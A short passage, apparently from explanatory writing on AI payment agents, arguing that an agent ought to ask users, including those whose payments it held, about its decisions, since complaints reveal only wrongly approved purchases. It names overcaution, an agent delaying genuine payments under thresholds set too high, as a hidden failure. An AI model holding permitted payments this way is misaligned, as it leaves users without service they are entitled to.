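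The agent should later ask a sample of users, including some whose payments it held, whether they were happy with its decision. Reports of unwanted purchases show only the mistakes it made by proceeding. Users whose genuine payments it delayed may stop using it, and unless they are asked, the developer won't learn that the thresholds were too high.
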